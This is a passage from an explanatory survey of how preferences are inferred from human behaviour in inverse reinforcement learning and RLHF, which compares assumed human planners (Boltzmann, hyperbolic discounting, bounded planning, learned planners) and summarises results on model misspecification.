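Some proposals measure simplicity differently, for example by penalising programs that run slowly. This seems reasonable for a brain, which has to decide quickly, and a commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* suggests it as a way to exclude perfectly rational planners. An agent that treated all its biases as goals and planned perfectly for them would need a lot of computation.

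The degenerate pairs need very little computation, though. The indifferent planner never uses the reward function, so it runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner doesn't look ahead, but it has to check the reward of every action, which means running the policy once per action. With 100 actions it is about 100 times slower. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, which would add about 7 bits for the greedy pair, and another that adds the running time itself, which would penalise it far more. Their Proposition 10, for which they only sketch a proof, removes even this penalty. If the planner receives the source code of the reward function and not just its values, it can recognise the wrapper, extract the policy and run it once. Like Proposition 7, this shows only that the degenerate pairs are close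 to the minimum, so the endorsed pair may be close to it too.

Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner also fails, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner.

One could instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one can mix the degenerate pairs. Daniel might act out of habit on weekdays, with the habits stored in his planner, and greedily at weekends, with everything he does then stored in his reward function. But if he uses the same skills all week, the planner and the reward function both have to describe them, and the total length could nearly double. One can avoid this duplication by cutting the shortest program for the policy in two, storing the first half in the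 planner and hiding the second in the decimal places of the rewards. The planner reads the digits, joins the two halves and runs the result. The planner and the reward function are then equally complex and together barely longer than the policy, even though the reward function is gibberish.

### One planner for many people

The comparison with physics suggests the more promising approach of watching many people and assuming that they all have the same planner. This excludes the indifferent planner, because a planner that ignores its input can't produce different behaviour in different people.

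Whether it also excludes the greedy planner depends on how we count. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a realistic planner takes 100,000 bits and each person's reward function takes 10,000. For 100 people, the realistic explanation takes 100,000 + 100 × 10,000 = 1.1 million bits. With the greedy planner, each reward function has to reproduce a whole person's behaviour, biases included, which may take 110,000 bits per person, or 11 million in total. The realistic explanation is then much shorter, but only if we describe each reward function separately. If one program may output all of them, it can store the realistic planner once, use it to compute what everyone does, and then add the usual wrapper. This makes the greedy explanation only slightly longer than the realistic one.

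The method therefore depends mainly on counting the reward functions separately, which creates another problem. The shortest description stores whatever people have in common once, in the planner, but people share wants as well as biases. If nearly everyone likes cake, the shortest description may put a habit of grabbing cake in the planner and leave the liking out of everyone's reward function. The sign problem also remains, because reversing the shared planner and all 100 reward functions gives the same behaviour with a description of about the same length.

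### Adding assumptions one bit at a time

A few obvious assumptions might make simplicity work. The same commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* proposes looking for a simple reward function and a planner that is good at achieving it. This would exclude the indifferent pair and anyone who always acts against their own interests, but the commenter admits that it also tends to pick out simple subgoals. For example, an observer might decide that Daniel wants money, because money helps him get most of the things he does want.

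Armstrong replies in the same discussion that rejecting any particular reward function takes at most one bit of information, but many others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. By Theorem 1, each of these is compatible with the policy, and pairing it with the indifferent planner takes roughly K(π) + K(R) bits. If the reward function is "Daniel wants to press as many lift buttons as possible", the pair might take only 50 bits more than his policy alone. In the first column of the table, that makes it almost 50,000 bits shorter than the endorsed pair.

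Another commenter objects that a single test can reject a large share of all reward functions. Someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when he could have hurt himself, gives us reason to dismiss every reward function that ranks the injury higher. The objection rightly implies that nobody has to go through the rivals one by one, but it doesn't reduce the total information required. A one-bit assumption removes half of the remaining probability. If the endorsed pair starts 50,000 bits behind, the assumptions must supply about 50,000 bits for it to catch up.

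People may not have to write out all 50,000 bits by hand. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI system that already understood human concepts might need only a short instruction referring it to existing material in which people have recorded their judgements about what others want and where they go wrong. Most of the information would come from that material.

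## Which assumptions let the methods work for humans?

Designers of practical methods choose in advance a small family of the planners that Theorem 1 allows. The method then looks for the reward function that best explains a person's behaviour, assuming the person plans in one of those ways. Behaviour alone can't confirm the choice of family, but researchers can compare that choice with what psychologists know about human error, and test whether it helps to predict people and leads to the conclusions that other people draw from the same behaviour.

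### Perfect planners and noisy planners

The simplest assumption is that people plan perfectly. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the first work on IRL made this assumption implicitly, because it didn't discuss how people choose their actions. The assumption leaves only one possible planner, ruling out the indifferent planner, the anti-greedy planner and the planners with reversed signs. If Daniel always takes the cake, then under this assumption he must like it at least as much as the salad.

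Restricting the planner still doesn't rule out one degenerate reward function, R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the agent does. R_π fits the behaviour whether the planner is perfect or greedy, because an agent that collects the maximum reward at every step can't do any better. Usable methods, including all those below, therefore restrict the reward function as well as the planner, for example by requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of a few features such as distance and price.

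The part of this assumption that concerns humans is that they always succeed at what they attempt. If Daniel prefers cake but once picks up the salad by mistake, the observer has to reject his true reward function, because under this assumption it gives that lunch a probability of zero.

Boltzmann rationality solves this problem. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, Rohin Shah said that a model of human choice mainly needs to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one. The second requirement makes preferences recoverable because it excludes the planners with reversed signs, which favour worse actions, and the indifferent planner, which doesn't respond to rewards. The model then describes a person who makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

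There is also a theoretical argument for the formula. Cundy and Filan cite work showing that it describes the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and can use only limited energy to find out which are better. On this reading, β measures the energy available. The argument is not specific to humans, although researchers have also used the formula to describe how people bet and which parts of an advert they look at.

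*Maximum causal entropy* methods, which grew out of 2008 work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, derive a Boltzmann planner differently. They look for the most random policy that collects, on average, as much of each feature as the person does. "Causal" means that each choice may depend only on what has happened so far. The idea is to attribute no more structure to people than the data require. Filan suggested to Shah that the variety of human biases is a reason to prefer such a model, since it assumes so little. Shah mostly agreed, but pointed out that the model with the fewest assumptions would have people act completely at random, which would reveal nothing about their rewards.

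The Boltzmann formula relies on the strong assumption that human errors are independent. Suppose Daniel actually values salad at 2 more than cake, with β = 1, but takes the cake on 20 days in a row. The formula gives him a 12 per cent chance of choosing cake on any one day, so the chance of 20 cakes is about 3 in 10 billion billion. If he valued cake at 2 more than salad, the chance of 20 cakes would be 8 per cent. The observer will therefore be almost certain that Daniel prefers cake, when he is in fact making the same mistake every day.

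### Building in known biases

If we know how people err, we can build the error into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people discount the near future steeply. A simple version divides a reward that is d days away by 1 + d. Then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the same person prefers to wait the extra day for the $110.

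A planner also has to predict its own later choices. A *naive* planner expects to keep its present priorities, while a *sophisticated* one foresees that they will change. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two doughnut shops. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route towards the café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar tastes, reaches the café by taking a longer route that avoids the doughnuts.

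The method infers preferences by using Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each of many possible agents. Each agent has a value for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a strength of discounting, a level of Boltzmann noise and a type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting). Alice's route implies that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not much more, or she would have walked past the shop. Assuming this bias therefore lets an observer put upper and lower limits on how strongly she prefers the café, using a route that would otherwise look like a mistake.

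Evans and colleagues then compared the model's inferences with people's. In their first experiment, 120 people saw two trips suggesting that the walker preferred the café, followed by one of the two routes. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 people saw one of the routes without the earlier trips and explained it in their own words. Most of their explanations matched something the model could represent, and the three most likely kinds were the same for the people and the model. In both cases, temptation came behind false beliefs and ordinary preferences because it fits these routes only if the walker's values lie in a narrow range.

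The third experiment is the most relevant, because its question was directly about preferences. Fifty people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, with the café trip being Beth's detour. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts. Of the fifty people, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is evidence against the idea that people simply count choices, but it is also compatible with an even split. The model's 0.59 is a degree of belief rather than a share of people, so its closeness to 54 per cent supports the model less than it seems to.

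Alice was also fictional, so the inferences could not be checked against a real person's preferences. The experiments show that the model's assumptions about error roughly match those of the human judges, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

Other researchers have added other human traits to their models. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) allows for people who plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings. Someone who overlooks part of a maze may head for the goal they value less because they see no way to reach the better one. Cundy and Filan model people who choose between familiar skills instead of considering every possible movement. To cross a city, such a person might consider walking or taking a taxi, but not borrowing a friend's bicycle. An observer who assumes they considered every option might conclude that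 they enjoy sitting in taxis. Including such skills greatly improved predictions of where real players were trying to go in Wikispeedia, a game of navigating between encyclopedia articles.

A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person near a hole always moves away from it, whatever rewards lie nearby. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns which reward is larger.

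All these methods take their list of biases from psychology. The observer can work out which of these biases a person has and how strong they are, but will mistake any bias missing from the list for noise or a preference.

### Short plans and confused goals

People sometimes make a mistake before the action that reveals it. Someone who locks themselves out of the house meant to close the door but forgot the keys. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, therefore allow errors at three points. The agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. It plans only a limited number of steps ahead, searches imperfectly, carries out the partial plan and then plans again. It also occasionally does something it didn't intend.

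The methods assume that people pursue their goals by looking a few steps ahead, guided by a rough sense of what seems promising. This assumption about people excludes planners that work against their own goals or ignore them. Together with a short list of possible goals, it is usually enough for an observer to identify the person's goal.

Alanqary and colleagues tested the model in a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, where each key opens only one door. In one scene, the agent uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second. As soon as the agent opened the first door, the 18 people whose answers they analysed recognised that it wanted the red gem, even though it could no longer reach it. The model, which assumes a limited planner, inferred the same goal. A Boltzmann planner works out the consequences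 of every action in advance, so a model that assumed one assigned less probability to the red gem and favoured a yellow gem that needed no key.

The other task was to stack lettered blocks into one of five words. When the agent stacked "paer", the 27 people in the analysis thought it was trying to spell "pear". The Boltzmann observer rated "reap" more likely, because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

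Across all scenes, the richer model's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the block task. The Boltzmann model did slightly better on maze scenes in which the agent took only a few false steps. It also did well on block-task scenes with poor planning, probably because the agent never had to undo more than a move or two.

The experimenters scripted the agents, so in this case there was a correct answer, and they paid participants according to the probability each gave it. But they wrote the scripts to include the three kinds of mistake in the model. The results are good evidence that people allow for such mistakes when judging others, but much weaker evidence about how often people make them.

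### Choosing a habit

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) keeps the Boltzmann formula but applies it to whole policies. Someone can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the shortest, but the person takes A four days in a row. Most of us would predict A on the fifth day. If the observer already knows that shorter is better, ordinary Boltzmann rationality still predicts B, because it assumes that past choices have no effect on later ones.

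In the *Boltzmann policy distribution*, a person picks a policy once and then follows it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β·J(π))

J(π) is the expected total discounted reward of policy π. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but after four days of A, the observer gives more weight to policies that take A. Planners that give up a great deal of reward remain very unlikely. The model now allows for planners with a quirk that is harmless or loses a moderate amount of reward, provided they are consistent. Laidlaw and Dragan support this with psychological research which found that people tend to behave consistently over time.

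In recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' moves no better than chance on all three kitchen layouts, and neither did a model of optimal play. The policy distribution predicted moves nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people's games, although it needed no human data beyond the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. Artificial cooks trained with the policy distribution also worked better with a simulated human partner than cooks trained with the Boltzmann model.

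The reward in Overcooked is known, so the experiment shows that the model describes human planning well but doesn't test whether it recovers what people want. Laidlaw and Dragan expect it to improve reward inference but leave this to future work. If people stick closely to one policy, an observer learns little more about their preferences from watching them do the same thing 40 times than from watching them do it once. An observer using this model would therefore be less sure than the Boltzmann observer that Daniel prefers cake, which is an improvement if he doesn't. But they would also need to see him in more varied situations to learn more.

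### Learning the planner

Since nobody can list every human bias, one option is to learn the planner from data as well. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network structured like a standard planning algorithm. The network takes an environment and a reward function and outputs a policy.

Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, so they use one network to model the person's planning in all of them. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which makes this network less likely to learn a separate rule for each environment. But this isn't enough to identify the rewards, because a network that minimises reward fits the behaviour just as well if all the rewards change sign. They therefore add one of two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

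If the observer *knows the rewards in some tasks*:

1. Train the network to reproduce the person's behaviour in those tasks from the known rewards.
2. Freeze the network, and adjust the rewards in the other tasks until its output matches the person's behaviour there.

If the observer instead assumes that the person is *close to optimal*:

1. Simulate optimal agents in random tasks, and train the network to behave like them.
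2. Freeze the network, and find rewards that roughly explain the person's behaviour.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards together until they fit better.

Tasks with known rewards rule out the reversed planner, because it would get them wrong. The other algorithm only makes the reversed planner unlikely. Its training starts from a good planner and will probably settle on a flawed version of it before reaching one that does everything backwards.

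Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Five kinds of simulated person had a bias. These were the naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted agent, one that was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one that was underconfident. The sixth kind was an optimal agent, and a version of each with Boltzmann noise brought the total to twelve. The algorithms received 8,000 demonstrations. The version with known rewards was given the rewards for 7,000 of these and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.

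The first column of figures shows how much reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum and averaged over all twelve. The second shows how often the inferred planner and rewards together predicted the optimal agent's actions after the walls moved.

| Observer's approach | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal person | 67.0% | 61.3% |
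| Assume a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn the planner, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row confirms Armstrong and Mindermann's argument in practice. Without a further assumption, the algorithm predicted actions better than any other, but its reward functions were almost worthless. Shah explained to Filan that the planner and the rewards together produce the right behaviour, but the rewards mean nothing by themselves. The result also supports Christiano's distinction between predicting people and knowing what they want, since choosing the method with the best predictions would have meant choosing the one with the worst reward functions.

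With either assumption, learning the planner did better on average than assuming a fixed one. But all five rows use a neural network, which plans only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning algorithm, the optimal agent's score rose to 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for the version with known rewards. They conclude that inexact planning reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it.

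Their full results suggest a narrower conclusion, that an exact planner is better if its assumptions are nearly right, but learning is safer if they might be badly wrong. The exact planner beat both learning methods for all six agents without noise, including the five biased ones. This is probably because these agents usually walked to the best square and stayed there, so their routes revealed which square it was, the most important fact about their rewards. With noisy agents the planner often failed badly, scoring only 8.7 per cent on the noisy version of the optimal agent, where both learning methods scored over 91. Its average across all twelve agents was 71.9 per cent, well below that of either learning method.

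Both extra assumptions are harder to justify for real people than for simulated ones. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so what a network learns in one may not carry over to another. We also don't often know exactly what someone wants. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because a second ticket adds as much to the chance of winning as the first, so two should be worth twice as much as one. But this is true only for people who weigh probabilities correctly, and whether they do is one of the things the network is supposed to learn.

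### Comparisons between two answers

The same assumption about error is built into the usual way of training language models on human preferences, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two answers and choose the better one. A reward model then gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices. The usual formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

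P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two actions and β = 1, so the scores can be inferred from people's choices, just as the value of Ruth's detour was. RLHF therefore excludes the same planners as Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that the people making the comparisons may make careless mistakes, but not the same mistake consistently. If a confident tone misleads most of them, the reward model gives confident answers higher scores, as if people wanted confidence.

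When people compare sequences of actions, a method also has to assume which property of the sequences they are judging. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, consider three possibilities. *Partial return* is the sum of the rewards within the sequence. *Regret* is the same shortfall as before, summed over the steps of the sequence. *Change in expected return* is the partial return plus the value of the state where the sequence ends, minus the value of the state where it starts. If each action has only one possible outcome, judging by regret or by change in expected return leads to the same preferences.

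Suppose Ruth likes coffee but slightly dislikes the detour to the café. We show her two short clips, one of her setting off for the café and one of her setting off straight for the office. Neither clip shows her getting coffee. By partial return, the detour is worth −0.41 and the straight route 0, so she should prefer the detour clip 40 per cent of the time. By regret, the detour loses nothing and the straight route loses 1.39, so she should prefer the detour clip 80 per cent of the time. If she judges by regret but we assume partial return, we will wrongly conclude that she enjoys the detour itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that confusing rewards with long-term values in this way leads to the worst possible behaviour in at least one simple example.

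Knox and others found in 2022 that regret describes people's comparisons better than partial return does. Most researchers still use partial return, which makes rewards easier to learn. Most language model training avoids the problem because it treats each answer as a single step, and regret and partial return hardly differ over a single step.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to reduce the mismatch by changing how people state their preferences, rather than changing the model. Their subjects learned the rules of a delivery game, including its rewards, and then compared pairs of routes. The simplest intervention displayed each route's partial return or regret next to it. With about 40 people per group, this moved their choices significantly towards the displayed measure. This is only a proof of concept, because calculating these numbers requires already knowing the reward function.

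Two other interventions could work in practice. One trains people to judge by a particular measure. With ten people per group, training in either partial return or regret brought people's judgements closer to that measure in the same game. In a new game with different rewards, the training still worked for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired people out. Untrained people were also already close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

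The other intervention changes only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people significantly towards partial return, though the effect was small and each group had only nine people. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" produced no significant shift towards regret. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to encourage people to judge by change in expected return moved them significantly towards regret instead.

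Most of the interventions also led to better reward functions, but training people to use partial return in the original game produced worse ones. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering rewards from partial returns. Getting people to follow the assumed model therefore doesn't help much if that model leaves the rewards ambiguous.

This is the only approach here that tries to make its assumption about humans true. It can do so only when people are answering questions, because researchers can't train Daniel to follow the Boltzmann formula when he chooses lunch. The researchers could tell that their interventions helped because they had taught the participants the rewards. When people answer from their own preferences, it would be much harder to tell whether a new question had clarified those preferences or changed them.

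### Restricting values instead of planners

One could also make assumptions about what people want. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that values form a structure of means and ends. Miriam values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. For an outcome o that affects other outcomes x₁ to xₙ,

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake, and Impact is how much o changes the expected value of each other outcome, given her beliefs. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her and its absence 0. If she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 30 to 10 per cent, the lower risk adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the vaccine's value. If she also values the injection itself at −0.5, being vaccinated is worth 1.5 to her.

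This structure lets an observer infer values that a person has never acted on. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, without having seen how he behaves around scorpions. A scorpion would threaten his health, and nearly everyone cares about their health. No other method in this section explains how to infer from observed choices what a person would prefer in situations that have never come up.

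But the structure doesn't separate wants from planning, and De Font-Reaulx still assumes that people act rationally on their values. Without that assumption, we could reverse the sign of everything Miriam values for its own sake. Her other values would reverse too, the formula would still hold, and a planner that picks the lowest-valued option would still take her to get vaccinated. The formula also allows any r(o), so to exclude strange reward functions we must also assume that people care about few things for their own sake and that these are much the same for everyone. That is plausible for health and pain, but less so for the many other things people care about.

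The table compares the assumptions by the planners they exclude, or make very unlikely, and the human evidence for them.

| Assumption | Planners excluded | Evidence from humans |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | All planners that ever make a mistake | Optimal play predicted Overcooked players no better than chance |
| Boltzmann rationality, maximum causal entropy | Those that ignore rewards, favour worse actions or repeat the same mistake | Used to describe betting and attention to adverts, but no better than chance in Overcooked |
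| Hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs | Those with any other systematic error | People explained scripted routes in similar ways; they split 54 to 46 on the walker's preference |
| Choice between familiar skills | Those that weigh every single movement, or have other systematic errors | Better predictions of Wikispeedia players' goals |
| Short plans, confused goals and slips | Those that ignore their goals or work against them | Correlations of 0.87 and 0.86 with people's judgements of scripted agents |
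| Boltzmann choice of a whole policy | Those that give up a great deal of reward | Nearly as good as imitation at predicting Overcooked players, with the reward known |
| Learned planner, with known rewards or a near-optimal person | Those that fail the known tasks, or stray far from optimal | None; Shah and colleagues used simulated people |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons | Those that make the same mistake in many comparisons | Training and rewording moved small groups closer to some of the assumed models |
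| Values as means and ends | None; it restricts rewards | No experiments on inferring preferences; de Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience on how people compute value |

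## How wrong are the inferred preferences when the assumed planner is wrong?

None of these assumptions describes people exactly, so every behavioural model of a human is somewhat misspecified. This is acceptable if a slightly wrong model leads to only slight errors in the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes about the planner an observer can tolerate.

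Suppose an agent wants R and has the planner g, but the observer assumes the planner f. The observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ that would explain it:

f(R′) = g(R)

The model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if R′ is equivalent to R whatever the agent wants. Skalse and Abate also require that f lead to an equivalent reward function when f is correct, and that f be able to explain every policy g produces.

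They use two standards of equivalence. The first requires R and R′ to have the same *optimal policies*, which is enough for a helper that optimises R′ perfectly. The second requires them to rank all policies in the same *order*, which is also enough for a helper that can make only modest improvements.

A change to a reward function is harmless if the result is equivalent to the original. Skalse and Abate prove that f is robust to g exactly when g behaves as f would after a harmless change to the reward. For example, an observer who assumes the wrong β gets only the scale of the rewards wrong, which changes neither the optimal policies nor the order of policies.

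### What the standard models tolerate

| Assumed planner | Optimal policies come out right if the real planner | Order of policies comes out right if the real planner |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | is also perfect | (no guarantee, even if it is perfect) |
| Boltzmann rationality | takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | meets a condition with no simple description | is of the same kind, with any weight on randomness |

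The assumption of perfect planning is not robust to any misspecification. A perfect planner's behaviour shows only which actions are optimal, so a change in preferences that preserves the optimal policies also preserves the behaviour. No planner that behaves differently can therefore pass the test. Even if the model is correct, the behaviour does not reveal the full ranking of policies. If Daniel always takes cake from a counter that also has salad and soup, his choice does not show whether he prefers salad or soup.

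Boltzmann rationality does better because it treats the most frequent action as the best one. This is correct for any agent that chooses the best action most often, whatever the pattern of its other choices. But ranking policies also requires knowing how much better one option is than another, and those estimates depend on the exact formula.

Suppose Daniel takes cake 60 per cent of the time, salad 30 per cent and soup 10 per cent. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives soup a value of 0, salad 1.10 and cake 1.79. But perhaps Daniel chooses each dish in proportion to its value to him, and soup is worth 1, salad 3 and cake 6. Cake is the best dish under both explanations, but they imply different preferences between salad and a coin toss for cake or soup. With the Boltzmann values, the toss is worth 0.90 and Daniel should prefer salad, but with the proportional values it is worth 3.5 and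 he should prefer the toss.

This tolerance covers unusual kinds of noise but not systematic errors such as those of the impulsive salad-lover.

Mistaking one noisy planner for the other also leads to errors. For example, a walker might choose between a street with one restaurant worth 1 and a street with ten restaurants worth 0.9 each. A Boltzmann planner slightly favours the street with one restaurant. A planner with an entropy bonus of weight 1 and no discounting values the street with ten at 0.9 + ln 10, or about 3.2, because it offers more options, and goes there 90 per cent of the time. An observer who assumed a Boltzmann planner would wrongly conclude that the food is better on the street with ten restaurants.

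### Small errors with large effects

The same theorems show that, under any of these models, a wrong discount factor can lead to inferred preferences that are not equivalent to the true ones. But even a slight departure from equivalence counts as a failure in these theorems, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct preferences.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured this error as a distance between the inferred and true reward functions. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A model is *ε-robust* if the distance is never more than ε. They proved that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, no model that is unaffected by potential shaping is ε-robust for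 any ε below 0.5. The result applies to all three standard models.

Ruth's café shows why. Suppose her discount factor is 0.91 but the observer assumes 0.9. To fit her behaviour, the inferred rewards must satisfy

detour + 0.9 × coffee = 1.39

One solution is a reward of −1,000 for the coffee and 901.39 for the detour. At Ruth's real discount factor, the detour is then worth 901.39 − 910 = −8.61. A helper that used these rewards would keep her away from a café she visits four days out of five.

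The same problem arises if the observer's model is right but a helper then plans with a different discount factor. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions that both fit the behaviour can then rank the policies in opposite orders.

The rewards in this example are extreme, though. To make the detour look bad, the coffee has to be worth less than −139, a hundred times the strength of the preference it helps to explain. If the observer knows that Ruth cares only about the coffee, the observer will infer that it is worth 1.54 instead of 1.53. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, but the limits must not exclude what the agent really wants.

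They prove a similar theorem for an observer who is wrong about where actions lead. In their example, an agent moves around a grid that may be slippery. On a slippery grid, a step to the right takes it straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, with equal probability. Suppose the grid isn't slippery and the agent steps right because it likes moving right. An observer who thinks the grid is slippery could explain this with a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, since these average 1. But on the real grid, a step to the right always takes the agent straight right, for a reward of −1, so this reward function implies that it should avoid going right.

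Skalse and Abate's last negative result concerns models that always predict behaviour almost perfectly. Suppose coffee is worth 10 to Ruth and the detour −8.99, so the café is better than the straight route by 0.01. If the detour were worth −9.01, the café would be worse by 0.01, but the probability that she takes the detour would only fall from 50.25 to 49.75 per cent. A tiny error in the predicted behaviour can therefore reverse the inferred order of policies. They show that this affects every continuous model, including both noisy ones.

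This result is less worrying than it sounds. The distance reflects the share of the possible gain that a helper might lose, and the whole gain here is only 0.01, so Ruth would hardly notice the loss. The results on discounting and on where actions lead are more serious because they apply even when the stakes are high. Skalse and Abate also point out that published estimates of human discount rates vary widely, so an observer is unlikely to have exactly the right one.

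### When better models give better answers

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether improving a model of human behaviour reliably improves the inferred rewards. They describe a reward function by a list of numbers, θ, and infer the θ that makes the observed actions most likely. They measure the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's real policy, which is zero if the model gives every action the right probability.

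In a worst-case example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 like low numbers, and people with θ near 1 like high ones. This person likes low numbers but is strongly drawn to a tiny interval around 1. The interval can be so narrow that they hardly ever choose from it, so the Boltzmann model remains almost exactly right about their behaviour overall. Yet no other number is a more likely choice for them than 1. An observer who sees them make a single choice, the number 1, wrongly infers that their θ is near 1.

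Hong and colleagues prove that if actions are continuous, a model of a person can be almost correct and still lead to badly wrong inferred preferences. For any set of observations, they show there is a possible person for whom the model's error is as small as one likes, but the squared error in the inferred preferences θ is more than half the largest possible. They consider this unlikely in practice because the person's departures from the model would have to coincide exactly with the actions the observer happens to see.

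To exclude such cases, they assume that the policies are *strongly log-concave* in θ. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · D

where θ̃ is the inferred value, θ* is the true one, and D is the average divergence between the person's policy and the model's prediction for someone with the true rewards. The constant c measures how quickly the fit deteriorates as θ moves away from its best value. The inferred θ fits the behaviour best by definition. If the model is nearly right, the true θ fits almost as well, and since the fit deteriorates quickly, the two must be close together.

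The condition can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up from the centre is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the agent go up can't tell whether θ is below 4 or above 6.

They also bound D when the discount factor is wrong:

D ≤ 2·|A|·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and real discount factors. So a small mistake about the discount factor has a limited effect, although the limit can be very loose. If Ruth's coffee is worth 2 and her discount factor is 0.91 instead of 0.9, the formula allows a divergence of 8.9, but the actual divergence is about 0.00003.

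This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem about discounting, but Hong and colleagues assume that only one θ fits the behaviour best, which rules out trading a terrible coffee against a wonderful detour. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. They also criticise the use of squared distance, because doubling every reward changes the distance a lot without changing the preferences.

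Hong and colleagues tested their optimistic result on simulated agents in small grids. The agents could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or risk a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3, and the observer had to infer the goal's value. Some agents underestimated how often they would slip, and others gave too little weight to the future. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the observer's model of the agent. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, when simulated pilots misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

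In the test with human data, ten people played a simplified version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the real human. They then gave the observer a series of models, starting with a nearly optimal pilot and gradually approaching the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the observer located the landing pad the player was aiming for.

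This evidence is encouraging but limited. The last model in the series was the imitation itself, so the error was bound to be small at that point, and the experiment mainly shows that the error shrank smoothly along the way. The observer also had to infer only one number, the horizontal position of the pad.

### Biases that reveal preferences

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan compared many biases in the same environments. They simulated the people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the answer. A rational agent calculates the value of each state from its rewards, its beliefs about what will happen next and its discount factor. The researchers changed one part of this calculation at a time, which gave them eight kinds of irrational agent:

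- a Boltzmann agent, which chooses noisily
- an agent that misjudges its control over chance events
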